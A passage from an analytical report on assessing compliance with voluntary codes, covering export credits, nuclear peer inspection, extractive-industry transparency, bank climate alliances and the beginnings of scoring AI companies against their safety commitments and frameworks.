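| | Remote | Gas escapes without burning | The satellite counts emergency flaring that the code allows |
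| Unit | Company | The company sells its dirtiest site | The company buys a dirty site in order to clean it up |
| | Site | The company moves dirty work elsewhere | The site takes over production from one that has closed |

Whether to measure amount or intensity should depend on what was promised. A pledge to end routine flaring concerns an amount, so an endorser that doubles its oil output and flares as much per barrel as before is moving away from the target. Intensity is more useful for judging whether managers run their operations better than others do, but it requires a good measure of output, which researchers often lack. Both main studies of Responsible Care used the number of employees to allow for a plant's size. By that measure, a plant that replaces workers with machines looks dirtier even if its emissions and output stay the same. Official data on changes in output were even less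 reliable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that a plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report the new level as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Signatories can also choose whichever measure suits them. In *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024*, the American Chemistry Council, which runs the code, reports a 14 percent fall in greenhouse gas intensity since 2017 but gives total emissions for sulfur oxides. It plays down a 2 percent rise in total emissions of hazardous air pollutants by noting that the number of plants reporting them rose by 14 percent. On those figures, emissions per reporting plant fell by about a tenth, but people living near the plants are exposed to the total. None of these figures compares members with non-members. An assessor can guard against selective reporting by choosing the measures before seeing the results and publishing the results for all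 of them.

Company totals can mislead in the oil industry because fields often change hands. The Oil and Gas Climate Initiative, a group of large oil companies, says its members have cut routine flaring by 72 percent since 2018, according to New Energy World. Global flaring has risen since 2022, but the two claims could both be true, because the group doesn't cover the whole industry and counts only routine flaring. Its members may have made the cut by capturing the gas or by selling fields to companies that still burn it. Satellite records for each site would help distinguish these explanations, because they would show whether a flare kept burning after the field was sold.

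## Identifying what makes signatories comply

As the Responsible Care audits suggest, inspection alone may not change conduct. A simple condition shows what else matters. A signatory that weighs only gains and losses keeps a costly promise when

c < pS + B

Here c is the cost of complying, p is the chance that somebody sees a breach, S is what the signatory loses if somebody does, and B is the benefit reserved for those who comply.

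Suppose a state-owned bank would give up $100 million in profit by refusing a loan that a code forbids. If it makes the loan, it expects a 20 percent chance that outsiders will notice and that it will lose $300 million in business as a result. Banks that comply also get cheaper funding worth $30 million. Complying is therefore worth 0.2 × $300 million + $30 million = $90 million, which is less than the $100 million in profit, so the bank makes the loan. If better monitoring raises the chance of detection to 50 percent, complying is worth $180 million and the bank refuses. A small improvement in monitoring, to just above 23 percent, would also be enough, as would a loss of more than $350 million in business at the original 20 percent.

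The benefit counts only if it depends on compliance. If every signatory gets the cheaper funding, B is zero and the original 90 falls to 60. If the bank loses the cheaper funding only when someone catches it breaking the code, B must also be multiplied by p, which gives 66. Many codes probably have this problem, because lenders and host governments can see who signed much more easily than who complied.

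The condition leaves out other reasons staff may follow a rule, such as habit, its presence in their standard contracts, or fear that their profession would think badly of them if they didn't. It also leaves out internal politics, since the department that profits from a breach may not bear the consequences. Nobody can measure p or S precisely. The condition is still useful for asking which of the four quantities a code changes, and three long-running regimes change different ones.

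### Export credits and the threat of matching

When a Brazilian power company buys a $10 million turbine, it compares loans as well as machines. Levit (2004), in *The Dynamics of International Trade Finance Regulation*, uses this example to explain why governments subsidize export credit. She models two countries competing for a $1,000 sale. Each has an even chance of winning if both subsidize or neither does. A subsidy costs $100, and a country that subsidizes alone has a 75 percent chance of winning. The table gives each country's expected loss.

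| | Y does not subsidize | Y subsidizes |
|---|---|---|
| **X does not subsidize** | X loses $500, Y loses $500 | X loses $750, Y loses $350 |
| **X subsidizes** | X loses $350, Y loses $750 | X loses $600, Y loses $600 |

X is $150 better off subsidizing whatever Y does, and the same is true for Y. Both therefore subsidize and lose $600 each, although they would lose $500 each if neither subsidized.

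Now suppose they promise not to subsidize, and Y may match any subsidy it discovers in time. Keeping the promise costs X the $150 advantage, so c is 150. If X cheats and Y matches, X's expected loss rises from $350 to $600, so S is 250. If complying brings no other benefit, X keeps its promise when the chance of a match is above 60 percent. The threat is also credible, because matching cuts Y's expected loss from $750 to $600. By contrast, an association that expels a member loses that member's fees.

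Governments have had an agreement of this kind since 1978. The OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) describes itself as a "Gentlemen's Agreement" that is not a formal OECD act. Its participants are the European Union and ten countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Britain. It covers government-backed export credits with repayment terms of two years or more, except those for military equipment and farm commodities.

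The Arrangement limits how generous these credits can be. The buyer must pay at least 15 percent of the contract value up front. Most loans must be repaid within 15 years, and loans for some power plants within 12. Fixed-rate government loans must carry a minimum interest rate linked to market rates, and agencies must also charge a minimum premium for the risk that the buyer won't repay.

Prior notification raises p. An agency must notify all the other participants at least ten days before committing to a large credit that lasts more than ten years or to one that uses certain other flexibilities. A participant that suspects another of offering overly generous terms can demand an explanation, which is due within two working days. It can then call a meeting, and the disputed terms cannot take effect until the meeting reaches an outcome. A rival can therefore often respond before the buyer has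 chosen a supplier.

S comes from a participant's right to match terms offered by another participant or by an outsider. The matching offer counts as compliant. Matching resembles the tariff retaliation that Downs and colleagues modeled, but it applies to one deal at a time, so a dispute over one turbine sale need not end the whole agreement.

Matching suits few other codes, because it works only when a breach harms a competitor that can respond in kind. If a bank finances a dam that floods a village, the harm falls on the villagers, and a rival bank would not punish it by financing another dam.

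Trade law gives governments one reason to comply with the OECD Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally prohibit export subsidies, but they exempt export credits that follow the Arrangement's interest rate provisions. The exemption depends on following those provisions, not on membership, so governments outside the Arrangement can use it too.

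Jennekens and Klasen's *How “safe” is the WTO “safe haven”?* explains that the safe haven covers only direct loans and interest rate support, not guarantees and insurance, which are more important in practice. A government that matches a rival's forbidden offer also can't use the match as a defense in a WTO dispute. The threat of a dispute is weak too, because cases take about 16 months on average, and by then the buyer has usually signed a contract.

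### How well the export credit rules have worked

Levit, a former lawyer at the Export-Import Bank of the United States, scored agencies on interest rates, repayment terms, credit size and premiums. Participants averaged 3.4 out of 4 in 2003. The seven largest economies among them averaged between 3.4 and 3.8 in the years she examined from 1982 onward.

These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because they come mainly from what agencies published about their own lending programs. An agency got full marks on a rule for explicitly claiming to follow it. Levit argues that agencies had little reason to exaggerate, since their customers would have preferred looser terms. That is a good point, but an agency could still make exceptions for important deals, and the details of individual deals were confidential. Missing information earned a quarter of a mark, and New Zealand scored only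 about 2.4 largely because it published little.

The rules at the time were also hard to break, because an agency could offer terms outside the limits if it notified the others and gave them a chance to match. Levit considers this flexibility a strength and describes noncompliance as virtually impossible for an agency that followed the procedure. A high compliance score therefore doesn't show that agencies kept to the limits in the deals where they had the most to lose by doing so. Some governments were also allegedly moving deals outside the rules, for example by giving aid with an unwritten understanding that the recipient would buy the donor's exports.

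Her comparison with non-participants has a selection problem, because she left out many that didn't comply. The average score of 3.0 among those she included may therefore overstate the Arrangement's influence on countries that had never joined. Within that group, countries applying to join the European Union scored 3.4, and they had an obvious reason to comply because applicants have to adopt EU law, which includes the Arrangement. But EU members scored about the same as the participants as a whole, so legal force doesn't seem to explain the high scores.

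The Arrangement's coal ban is an easier test of compliance than it looks. It now forbids support for new coal-fired power plants without carbon capture, and for equipment for existing plants unless the equipment reduces pollution without extending the plant's life or capacity. But participants agreed to the ban in October 2021, after South Korea, the G7 and China had all announced that year that they would stop supporting new coal plants abroad. Most of the governments involved therefore had to change less to comply, much as whaling quotas once matched what the industry wanted to catch. The ban may still make it harder for a later government to resume support, since any new exception for cleaner coal technology needs consensus.

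Chinese lending puts more strain on the Arrangement. China is not a participant, so it can offer longer or cheaper loans without notifying anyone. Bunte, Gertz and Zeitz (2020), in *Cascading Noncompliance*, argue that this pressure spreads through the membership. In their model, the value of complying to country i at time t is

U = π − μ − Σ(exposure to j × noncompliance of j)

π is the direct benefit of the regime, and μ is the direct cost of following it. The sum runs over all other countries j, inside or outside the regime. Exposure is j's share of i's total exposure to other countries, for example as trade competitors. Noncompliance is 1 if j breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't.

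Suppose, using invented numbers, that π − μ is 0.3 for every country and China is the only one breaking the rules. Country A has 40 percent of its exposure to China, so complying is worth 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and A stops complying. Country B has 20 percent of its exposure to China and 25 percent to A. Complying was worth 0.1 to B while A complied, but after A stops it is worth −0.15, so B stops too. Country C has 10 percent of its exposure to China, 10 percent to A and 15 percent to B. China's lending alone would not have made C stop, but after A and B stop, complying is worth −0.05 to C.

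Bunte and colleagues found that the participants most exposed to Chinese trade competition were the first to depart from the regime, and that others later did so in response. They count behavior that goes against the agreement's shared purpose as noncompliance, even when no formal rule forbids it. Levit looked mainly at whether agencies' published terms followed the written limits, which may partly explain why she reached a more favorable conclusion.

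Matching is less effective against Chinese offers. Participants may match them, but must first make "every reasonable effort" to verify the terms. Exporters complain that this is difficult because the terms are usually confidential. Negotiations on a wider agreement that would include China began in 2012. According to Jennekens and Klasen, eleven governments suspended the technical talks in 2020, citing in particular a lack of commitment to transparency.

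The participants loosened their own rules in 2023, raising the maximum repayment term to 15 years for most projects and 22 for climate-related ones, according to the Berne Union's *Landmark modernisation for OECD Arrangement on export credits*. The usual limits were 8.5 or 10 years when Levit wrote. Atkins, in *Coming to an Arrangement*, presents the reform as an attempt to stay competitive with countries such as China and India. A 14-year loan that would once have breached the rules may now comply with them.

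The regime survives, although it appeared to Bunte and colleagues in 2020 to be breaking down. Participants updated the text in January 2026, and exporters and banks still want it. Business at OECD and the European Banking Federation call it a "cornerstone of the global trading system" in their *Statement on the Future of the OECD Arrangement* (2026). Their members use government-backed credit, so they have an interest in the regime's survival, though not necessarily in strict limits.

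### Nuclear inspectors with a regulator behind them

An accident at one nuclear plant can turn voters and regulators against all of them, which gives operators a reason to watch each other even though they can't punish a careless rival by being careless too. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes how the American nuclear industry transformed its safety standards after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and treats its self-regulation as a surprising success.

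The U.S. nuclear power industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Its members include the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other power companies. The teams watch people work, compare their findings with those from earlier visits, and present the results to the company's executives. INPO also gives each plant a confidential grade, which in the 1980s ran from 1 (best) to 5.

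The failure at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant is unusually well documented. The company's president sent the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission a letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the plant's history (Austin, 1988). INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline there in December 1984 and told the company's top two executives. A year later they gave the plant a grade of 5, on a scale where lower is better. In 1986 Pate met both executives privately, and that autumn the grade improved to 4.

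On March 31, 1987, the commission ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. In the company's internal investigation, people who had worked there described video games and rubber band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. INPO had seen the low standards but had not discovered how bad they were. The commission learned of the problems from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. They had told management first, without success.

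The executives received more than two years of increasingly blunt warnings, but INPO could not close the plant. Pate wrote that management had been "defensive from the top down". INPO was likely to detect poor management, so p was high, but S remained low until the regulator acted. If c is 100, B is 30 and S is only 60, even certain detection does not secure compliance.

The plant's insurer could have raised S earlier. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited had required the company, as a condition of cover, to let INPO send the insurer every evaluation report. The company agreed in November 1984, so the insurer was entitled to the poor reports that followed. An insurer can respond to a poor grade by charging more or withdrawing cover, even if the grade stays confidential. At Peach Bottom, this arrangement evidently didn't change the company's behavior enough to prevent the shutdown.

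After the shutdown, INPO took its criticism beyond the company's executives. Pate briefed a committee of the company's board and asked the company to give his January 1988 letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and senior officials at the commission. He objected that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. The chief executive and Austin both left their posts that year. INPO probably contributed to their departures, but the plant was already closed and the regulator was also demanding changes, so we can't tell how much peer pressure would have achieved alone.

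Peach Bottom also shows a limit of the condition, which treats a company as a single decision-maker. The operators got the benefit of sleeping on shift, while most of the cost of the shutdown fell on others. More monitoring may also have backfired. Pate thought the operators resented the General Electric engineers as outsiders and probably behaved worse because of it.

Rees's favorable account of INPO is hard to test because every American nuclear operator is a member. This rules out self-selection but leaves no non-members for comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so improvements since 1979 can't all be credited to INPO.

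The World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded by operators in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, offers a rough contrast with INPO. Its members include many state-owned companies. Like INPO, it organised peer reviews, but before the Fukushima disaster in 2011 it had no equivalent of INPO's grades, no common insurer using its findings and no single regulator backing it. Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the Fukushima plant, was a member. After the disaster, the association made its reviews more frequent and extended them to plant design and emergency preparation.

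Stronger sanctions might not have prevented Fukushima. A tsunami overwhelmed a plant with inadequate flood defenses, and the association's earlier reviews had concentrated on how staff operated plants. If inspectors don't examine the sea wall, p is close to zero for that danger, however large S is.

### Transparency in oil and mining

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) asks governments to publish what oil, gas and mining companies pay them, and other information such as who holds licences. In each country, a group of officials, companies and civil society organisations oversees the work. The initiative periodically assesses each country against its standard, a process called validation. The initiative's international board then decides what the country must fix and can suspend the country.

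This raises p, because a government does not assess its own compliance. Validation can also produce specific demands. *EITI Hands Nigeria 15 Corrective Actions for Execution Before 2026 Validation Exercise* (Addeh, 2024) reports that the board's list for Nigeria included publishing information on transfers of oil, gas and mining licenses. Nigeria later asked to delay its next validation by 12 months for lack of money. *Nigeria Risks EITI Sanction as Board Declines 12-month Validation Extension Request* (Addeh, 2026) reports that the board refused and insisted on starting on July 1, 2026.

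Deadlines have been a problem from early on. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EITI Board agrees status of 20 countries* records that 17 of the 32 countries then in the program asked for more time to complete validation. The board turned down Equatorial Guinea's request and refused to let São Tomé and Príncipe suspend itself, so a government could not pause its obligations when they became inconvenient.

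Suspension hurts only a government that values its membership. EITI's *The Board agreed to remove Ethiopia from the Validation schedule* (2025) describes Ethiopia's case. The board suspended the country in July 2022 for missing a reporting deadline. Ethiopia's national group has not met since that year, and its national secretariat has been disbanded. In 2025 the board stopped trying, for the time being, to schedule an assessment. Suspension may have informed investors and citizens that Ethiopia had stopped reporting, but it didn't get the country to publish the reports.

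Azerbaijan is a clearer test because complying would have required its government to make a political concession. It was one of the first countries to join, and it published its oil revenues. But the standard also requires governments to let civil society groups take part freely, and Azerbaijan had restricted them. In March 2017 the board suspended the country, and the government withdrew the next day. European development banks still later lent for the pipeline that carries Azerbaijani gas to Europe. The government kept both its restrictions and its access to this finance, so S was evidently small. A board can't impose a penalty larger than what a government would lose by leaving.

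Boards may also hesitate to use the penalties they have. Civil society members of the EITI board protested when it recognised serious restrictions in the Philippines but did not suspend the country. Publish What You Pay's *Statement by the Civil Society Constituency of the EITI Board* warned that other governments would now argue that they should avoid suspension too. That would lower the penalty that every member expects. The board may have thought it would have more influence over the Philippines if the country stayed in. It can also take intermediate steps, such as the "enhanced scrutiny" it has applied to Tanzania and Madagascar.

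Some cross-country studies find that membership limits corruption in resource-rich countries, while others find no improvement. Most rely on surveys that ask experts or business people how corrupt they think a country is, and publishing more information could make it seem more or less corrupt. Selection is a problem here too, because governments often join during wider reforms or when they want help from foreign lenders.

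Publishing payments also doesn't prevent theft by itself. If a report shows that a state oil company received $500 million and passed only $400 million to the treasury, someone still has to ask about the missing $100 million. A prosecutor, parliament or newspaper can do that only if the government lets them. Restrictions on civil society matter so much to the initiative because they weaken the groups that could use the disclosures to push for penalties.

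### Are these regimes still voluntary?

All three regimes are voluntary codes in the broad sense, but we can infer little from that about how free a particular institution is to ignore the rules.

A participant in the Arrangement can leave with 180 days' notice. Japan, Norway or the European Union as a whole could choose to do so, though they would lose the right to advance notice of other participants' offers. A French or German export credit agency does not have that choice, because EU law makes the rules binding on it.

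American operators have little practical freedom to refuse INPO's inspections, although the program is formally voluntary. An operator's insurer demands the inspection reports, and refusing would attract the attention of a regulator that can close its plants. Operators still have some freedom over how they respond to a recommendation, which Philadelphia Electric used for more than two years.

Governments have the most freedom under the EITI, as Azerbaijan showed by leaving it. Companies may have much less. For example, a 2007 Nigerian law makes reporting compulsory for oil and mining companies, including the state-owned oil company. Some AI laws similarly penalize companies for breaking safety frameworks they wrote themselves.

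An assessor should ask what a particular signatory would lose if it stopped complying. If it would lose only its place on a list of members, the code depends on how much the signatory values that place. If it would lose its insurance, operating license or next export contract, other institutions are doing much of the enforcement, and the code may weaken when they lose interest.

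## Recording who leaves and what they give up

Outside pressure can also work against a code and lead members to leave. A departure is evidence that membership had become more of a burden to the institution than it was worth. A code that nobody ever leaves may require little of its members, though there are exceptions. American nuclear operators, for example, stay in INPO because their insurer and regulator make leaving impractical.

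The cost that drives a member out need not be the cost of obeying the rules. Roughly, an institution leaves when

c + L > V

Here c is again the cost of complying, L is the legal and political cost of appearing on the list of members, and V is the value of membership to the member. Suppose that for a bank V is $20 million a year and c is $5 million. If politicians start punishing members and L rises from zero to $40 million, the bank leaves, even though complying still costs only $5 million. If L stays at zero but new rules raise c to $30 million, the bank also leaves, but this time its departure is evidence that the code is demanding.

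A bank's conduct after it leaves helps to show whether it left because of c, which gives it a reason to drop the expensive practice, or because of L, which lets it keep the practice. An assessor should record the date of each departure, the reason the institution gave, the pressure on it at the time, and the policies it kept or dropped, then check those policies again a year or two later. Assessors should be most skeptical of the stated reason, because institutions write it with regulators and customers in mind.

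### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

In April 2021, 43 banks from 23 countries launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with United Nations backing, BankTrack reported at the time. Membership later peaked at nearly 150, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

By signing the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Commitment Statement* (2021), each bank promised to bring the emissions from its lending and investments to net zero by 2050 (with any remaining emissions balanced by removals), on a path consistent with 1.5°C of warming. It also promised to set 2030 targets for the most polluting sectors and to publish its progress every year. Members had 18 months to set their first targets. A bank could deviate from the detailed guidelines if it gave reasons ("comply-or-explain"), and it did not have to stop lending to fossil fuel companies.

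Political pressure against membership rose first in the United States. In 2023 the Texas attorney general began reviewing whether membership broke a state law against contracts with banks that boycott oil and gas. Republicans in Congress and in other states also opened inquiries. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025) reports that Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo left in December 2024, and that Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had followed by January 7, 2025. Canada's six largest banks also left. Argus Media reports that the Texas attorney general's office then closed its reviews of four of the American banks, so some of them benefited immediately from leaving.

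This looks like a rise in L, but c was about to rise as well. In March 2024 the members had voted for stricter guidelines that required their targets to cover capital markets business, such as arranging bond sales, from November 2025. That is a large business for Wall Street banks. V may also have been small. Researchers who interviewed more than 80 executives and activists argue in Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* that the banks "didn't need much of a push", because the alliance had never made much business sense.

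The 129 remaining banks then voted to change the rules in April 2025, according to BankTrack's *‘Net Zero banks’ turn their back on crucial 1.5ºC climate target* (2025). They replaced the 1.5°C requirement with "well below 2ºC, striving for 1.5ºC", turned the comply-or-explain rules into recommendations and dropped the requirement on capital markets. Triodos, a Dutch bank, left the same day because the new rules were too weak, ESG Dive reported. A count of departures alone would not show that Triodos and JPMorgan left for different reasons.

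Loosening the rules did not keep the alliance open. In August its steering group asked members to vote on changing it from a membership organization into published guidance, and it closed on October 3, 2025 (Insurance Journal (2025)).

A compliance score would have missed most of this. Two months before it left, Morgan Stanley said it would base its targets on scenarios of 1.5 to 1.7°C, which fell short of the rules then in force. The same scenarios would probably have met the rules in force six months after that announcement.

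### Whether members had lent differently

The alliance's collapse matters less if it had never changed what banks financed. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) tested this by comparing banks that had made net-zero commitments with banks that had not. It used European credit registry data, which are the loan records banks must file with the authorities.

They tested whether committed banks lent less to polluters and more to renewable energy, or kept lending to polluters and pressed them to improve. The banks did not cut credit to the sectors they had targeted or increase financing for renewables projects. Their borrowers were no more likely than other companies to set emissions targets or to reduce their verified emissions. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate-sized effects, which makes this stronger evidence than Hale and colleagues' estimate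 for the Equator Principles, which had a wide margin of error.

An earlier version of the paper, by Sastry and colleagues, covers bank lending in 19 European countries. In it, committed banks reduced credit to their priority sectors by about as much as other banks did. A member could easily have claimed success by reporting only its own reduction.

The earlier version also found strong selection, with the largest banks and those already most exposed to polluting industries more likely to commit. Committing then raised a bank's ESG rating, a commercial score for environmental, social and governance performance, with no detectable change in its lending. That is close to the definition of window dressing. The banks may have intended to act later, since the main deadline was 2050, but they also had targets to meet by 2030.

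### Departures from the Equator Principles

On March 5, 2024, the Equator Principles website no longer listed JPMorgan, Citi, Wells Fargo and Bank of America. Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024) collected the banks' explanations in *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*. Two European lenders, the Dutch development bank FMO (2024) and Nordea, explained their departures in public statements. FMO left in January 2024 and Nordea left in April 2026.

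| Bank | Stated reason | What it said it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | The organisation's restructuring | An unchanged commitment to best practice in judging project risks |
| Wells Fargo | The organisation's restructuring | Consideration of the Principles "where we deem appropriate" |
| JPMorgan | Its own experts and procedures made membership unnecessary | In-house standards aligned with the Principles |
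| Bank of America | None quoted | The Principles' objectives, as part of its risk policy |
| FMO | Growing EU regulation, and joint work with other European development banks | International Finance Corporation standards for higher-risk deals, including corporate loans |
| Nordea | Its own credit process now covers these risks | "Stringent ESG criteria" for all project finance |

From January 2024 existing members had to become signatories under new legal arrangements, so even banks that had stayed for years by default had to decide whether to remain. FMO called this a "logical moment" to reconsider. The annual fee, only £7,500 in 2026, was too small to be the obstacle. Fear of antitrust claims probably mattered more to the American banks, because Republican politicians had been suggesting that joint environmental commitments broke competition law. JPMorgan's spokesperson stressed that the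 bank was "never bound by third-party dictates or approvals", which a lawyer worried about such a claim would want on record. The statement is odd, though, because the code the bank had signed forbade certain loans.

FMO's promise is the easiest to test because it specifies a standard and the deals it applies to. Wells Fargo could keep its promise without applying the Principles to a single loan. Once a bank leaves, it no longer has to file the annual report that outsiders might use to check whether it is keeping its promise, though Equator Principles' *Signatories &amp; EPFI Reporting* makes clear that the code's office never verified those reports.

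Membership has since shrunk but not collapsed. Ten signatories left voluntarily in 2024, compared with five the year before, according to Net Zero Investor's *Nordea exits environmental project finance network*. Bank of Kaohsiung in Taiwan joined in March 2025 and left about a year later. Commerzbank, the Turkish bank Garanti BBVA and the French export credit agency Bpifrance Assurance Export also joined in 2025, and Sweden's export credit agency, EKN, followed in September 2026 (Equator Principles (2026)). Signatories reported 25 percent more deals under the code in 2024 than in the previous year, despite the American departures, though this could reflect a busy year for project finance more than growth in the code's influence.

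Nordea gave up very little by leaving the code, under which it closed one project finance deal in 2025. Three months after it left, the campaign group Reclaim Finance published a statement about the bank's approach to liquefied natural gas, *Nordea’s new policy stands apart from European banks support for LNG expansion* (2026). Nordea evidently tightened its own rules in the same year that it left the code.

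### A public pension manager drops its target

CPP Investments manages the money of Canada's national pension plan, C$714 billion in 2025, on behalf of about 22 million people. In 2022 it pledged to bring its portfolio and operations to net zero by 2050. Like an AI company's safety framework, the pledge had only one signatory, so the fund could leave it by editing its own website.

CPP Investments dropped its net-zero target in May 2025. Its *Approach to Sustainability* blames legal developments in Canada and pressure to adopt interim targets, which the fund feared could lead to decisions "misaligned with our investment strategy". *Canada Pension Plan just ditched its net-zero target* (McIntyre, 2025) links the decision to a June 2024 amendment to Canada's Competition Act that exposed companies to legal challenges over environmental claims they could not substantiate. In the terms used for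 export credits and nuclear plants, the amendment raised both p and S for an empty promise, and a signatory can respond by keeping the promise or withdrawing it.

The law can't be the whole explanation, because Canada's seven other largest public pension funds had kept their climate commitments at that point. A fund executive told Investment Executive that legal developments were "but one variable" and that the fund had not changed how it considered climate when investing. But the fund had also said interim milestones might force it to invest differently. Both statements make sense if the target had not yet affected what the fund bought, in which case it gave up a future constraint without changing its current practice.

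The fund did stop talking about one of its climate goals by early 2026, according to the campaign group Shift in Global News' *Canadian pension funds increasingly diverging in climate approach*. It had planned to raise its green and transition assets from $66 billion in fiscal 2022 to at least $130 billion by 2030. The fund still advertises a 41 percent fall in its carbon footprint since fiscal 2020. That is weak evidence about its conduct after May 2025, because most of the period came before that date and a footprint measured against companies' market value also falls when share prices rise.

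Meanwhile, its disclosure became more detailed. In August 2026, CPP Investments (2026) sorted a $787 billion portfolio by carbon intensity and by whether each company showed evidence of planning for lower emissions. About $104 billion was in companies above its intensity threshold, and the fund had found no such evidence for 63 percent of that money. It warned that missing evidence does not mean a company has no plan, and that the new disclosure does not change its investment strategy. The fund will publish these figures every year, but they start ten months after it dropped the target, so they don't show what the portfolio looked like before then.

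### Did the codes fail, or did the practices survive?

These departures have three possible explanations, each of which leads to different predictions. The codes may have worked until political opposition to them grew. Members may have made the practices routine and no longer needed the membership. Or the codes may never have changed anything.

| Reading | Before the departure | After the departure |
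|---|---|---|
| The code failed when politics turned | The code has changed members' conduct | Leavers return to their old conduct |
| Practices outlived membership | The code has changed members' conduct | Leavers keep the new conduct |
| The code never had an effect | Members act as they would have anyway | Leaving changes nothing |

For the banking alliance, the lending study supports the third reading. The banks' published policies are harder to classify. GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance* reports that all six American banks said when they left that their own climate targets remained in place. Wells Fargo dropped its 2030 goal in February 2025, about two months after leaving, so an assessor who had checked only in January would have recorded that the bank kept its policy.

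The TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2025* (2025) scored 36 banks on their climate policies and disclosures, and 95 percent of scores did not change from the previous year, even though the alliance was collapsing. Scores were already low, so they had little room to fall. Where banks did revise their net-zero commitments and fossil fuel policies, they often replaced firm language with vaguer wording. A simple first test would be to compare the scores of banks that left, banks that stayed and banks that never joined. Those scores measure documents rather than lending, so the better test is to extend the credit registry study past 2025 and add American loans.

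State ownership doesn't reliably predict which institutions leave a code and which stay. The six American banks are private, but so is every other large American bank, so we can't separate the effect of ownership from that of their home country's politics. DBS, whose largest shareholder is Singapore's state investor Temasek, kept its net-zero plans after the alliance closed, but so did its local rivals OCBC and UOB (Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure*). Among Equator signatories, state-backed FMO left while two state-backed export credit agencies joined. The closest comparison is in Canada, where La Caisse, Quebec's public pension manager, reaffirmed its climate commitments and set a goal of $400 billion in climate investments by 2030, while CPP Investments retreated under the same federal law. These few cases show at most that a government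 owner doesn't by itself keep an institution in a code or push it out.

The Equator Principles offer the best chance of an answer because there is some evidence that they had an effect. Amiram and colleagues found that the four American banks that left in 2024 had put environmental covenants in more of their loan contracts after joining. A researcher could now compare their loans before and after leaving. If the covenants disappear from the four banks' new loans but not from those of banks that stayed, the code, or the pressure that came with it, was keeping them there. If the covenants remain, either the practice no longer depends on the code or the code never caused it.

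Loans shared with current signatories would blur this result too, so the revealing projects are the ones with no signatory left among the lenders.

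## Scoring AI companies against their safety commitments

AI companies began signing voluntary codes only in 2023, so their record is much shorter than that of banks or chemical plants. But the leading companies publish a safety report, often called a system card, with most major models. An assessor can compare that report with the rules the company wrote for itself.

### The promises

The White House obtained the first commitments in July 2023 from seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight commitments that each company accepted. These included red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), sharing information about risks with governments and other companies,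 and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company could therefore release a new model slightly less powerful than its best rival's without the commitments applying to it. The September version used the signatory's own best model as the threshold instead, which made the commitments harder to avoid.

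At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier AI safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore not published a framework, and publication is the easiest part of the promise to check.

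Companies can also choose to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under a clause that METR quotes, signatories define their own tiers of risk, which must be measurable. Two companies could therefore both comply while setting quite different limits.

### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because the company has since publicly applied it to several models. OpenAI identifies capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself.

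The framework sets two thresholds for each capability, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model can reach "High" by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

Next, the company tests the model. For cybersecurity, OpenAI has used hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications and simulated computer networks. If a model does well on all three, OpenAI treats the results as a sign that it can't rule out High capability. They don't prove that the model has reached that level, since real targets have defenders who respond.

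Finally, the company applies safeguards or holds the model back. A model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. Executives can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

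Other frameworks are similar, though not all go as far. METR found that nine of the twelve included conditions for halting a release and eight included conditions for halting development. Several companies have since weakened these clauses.

The company that wants to release the model also chooses the tests and interprets the results. If holding a model back would be expensive, the company can avoid that cost, without breaking any rule, by finding that the model is below the threshold. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach such findings. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result.

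### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen White House signatories on their conduct up to the end of 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

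The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13 percent. Companies did especially badly on securing model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

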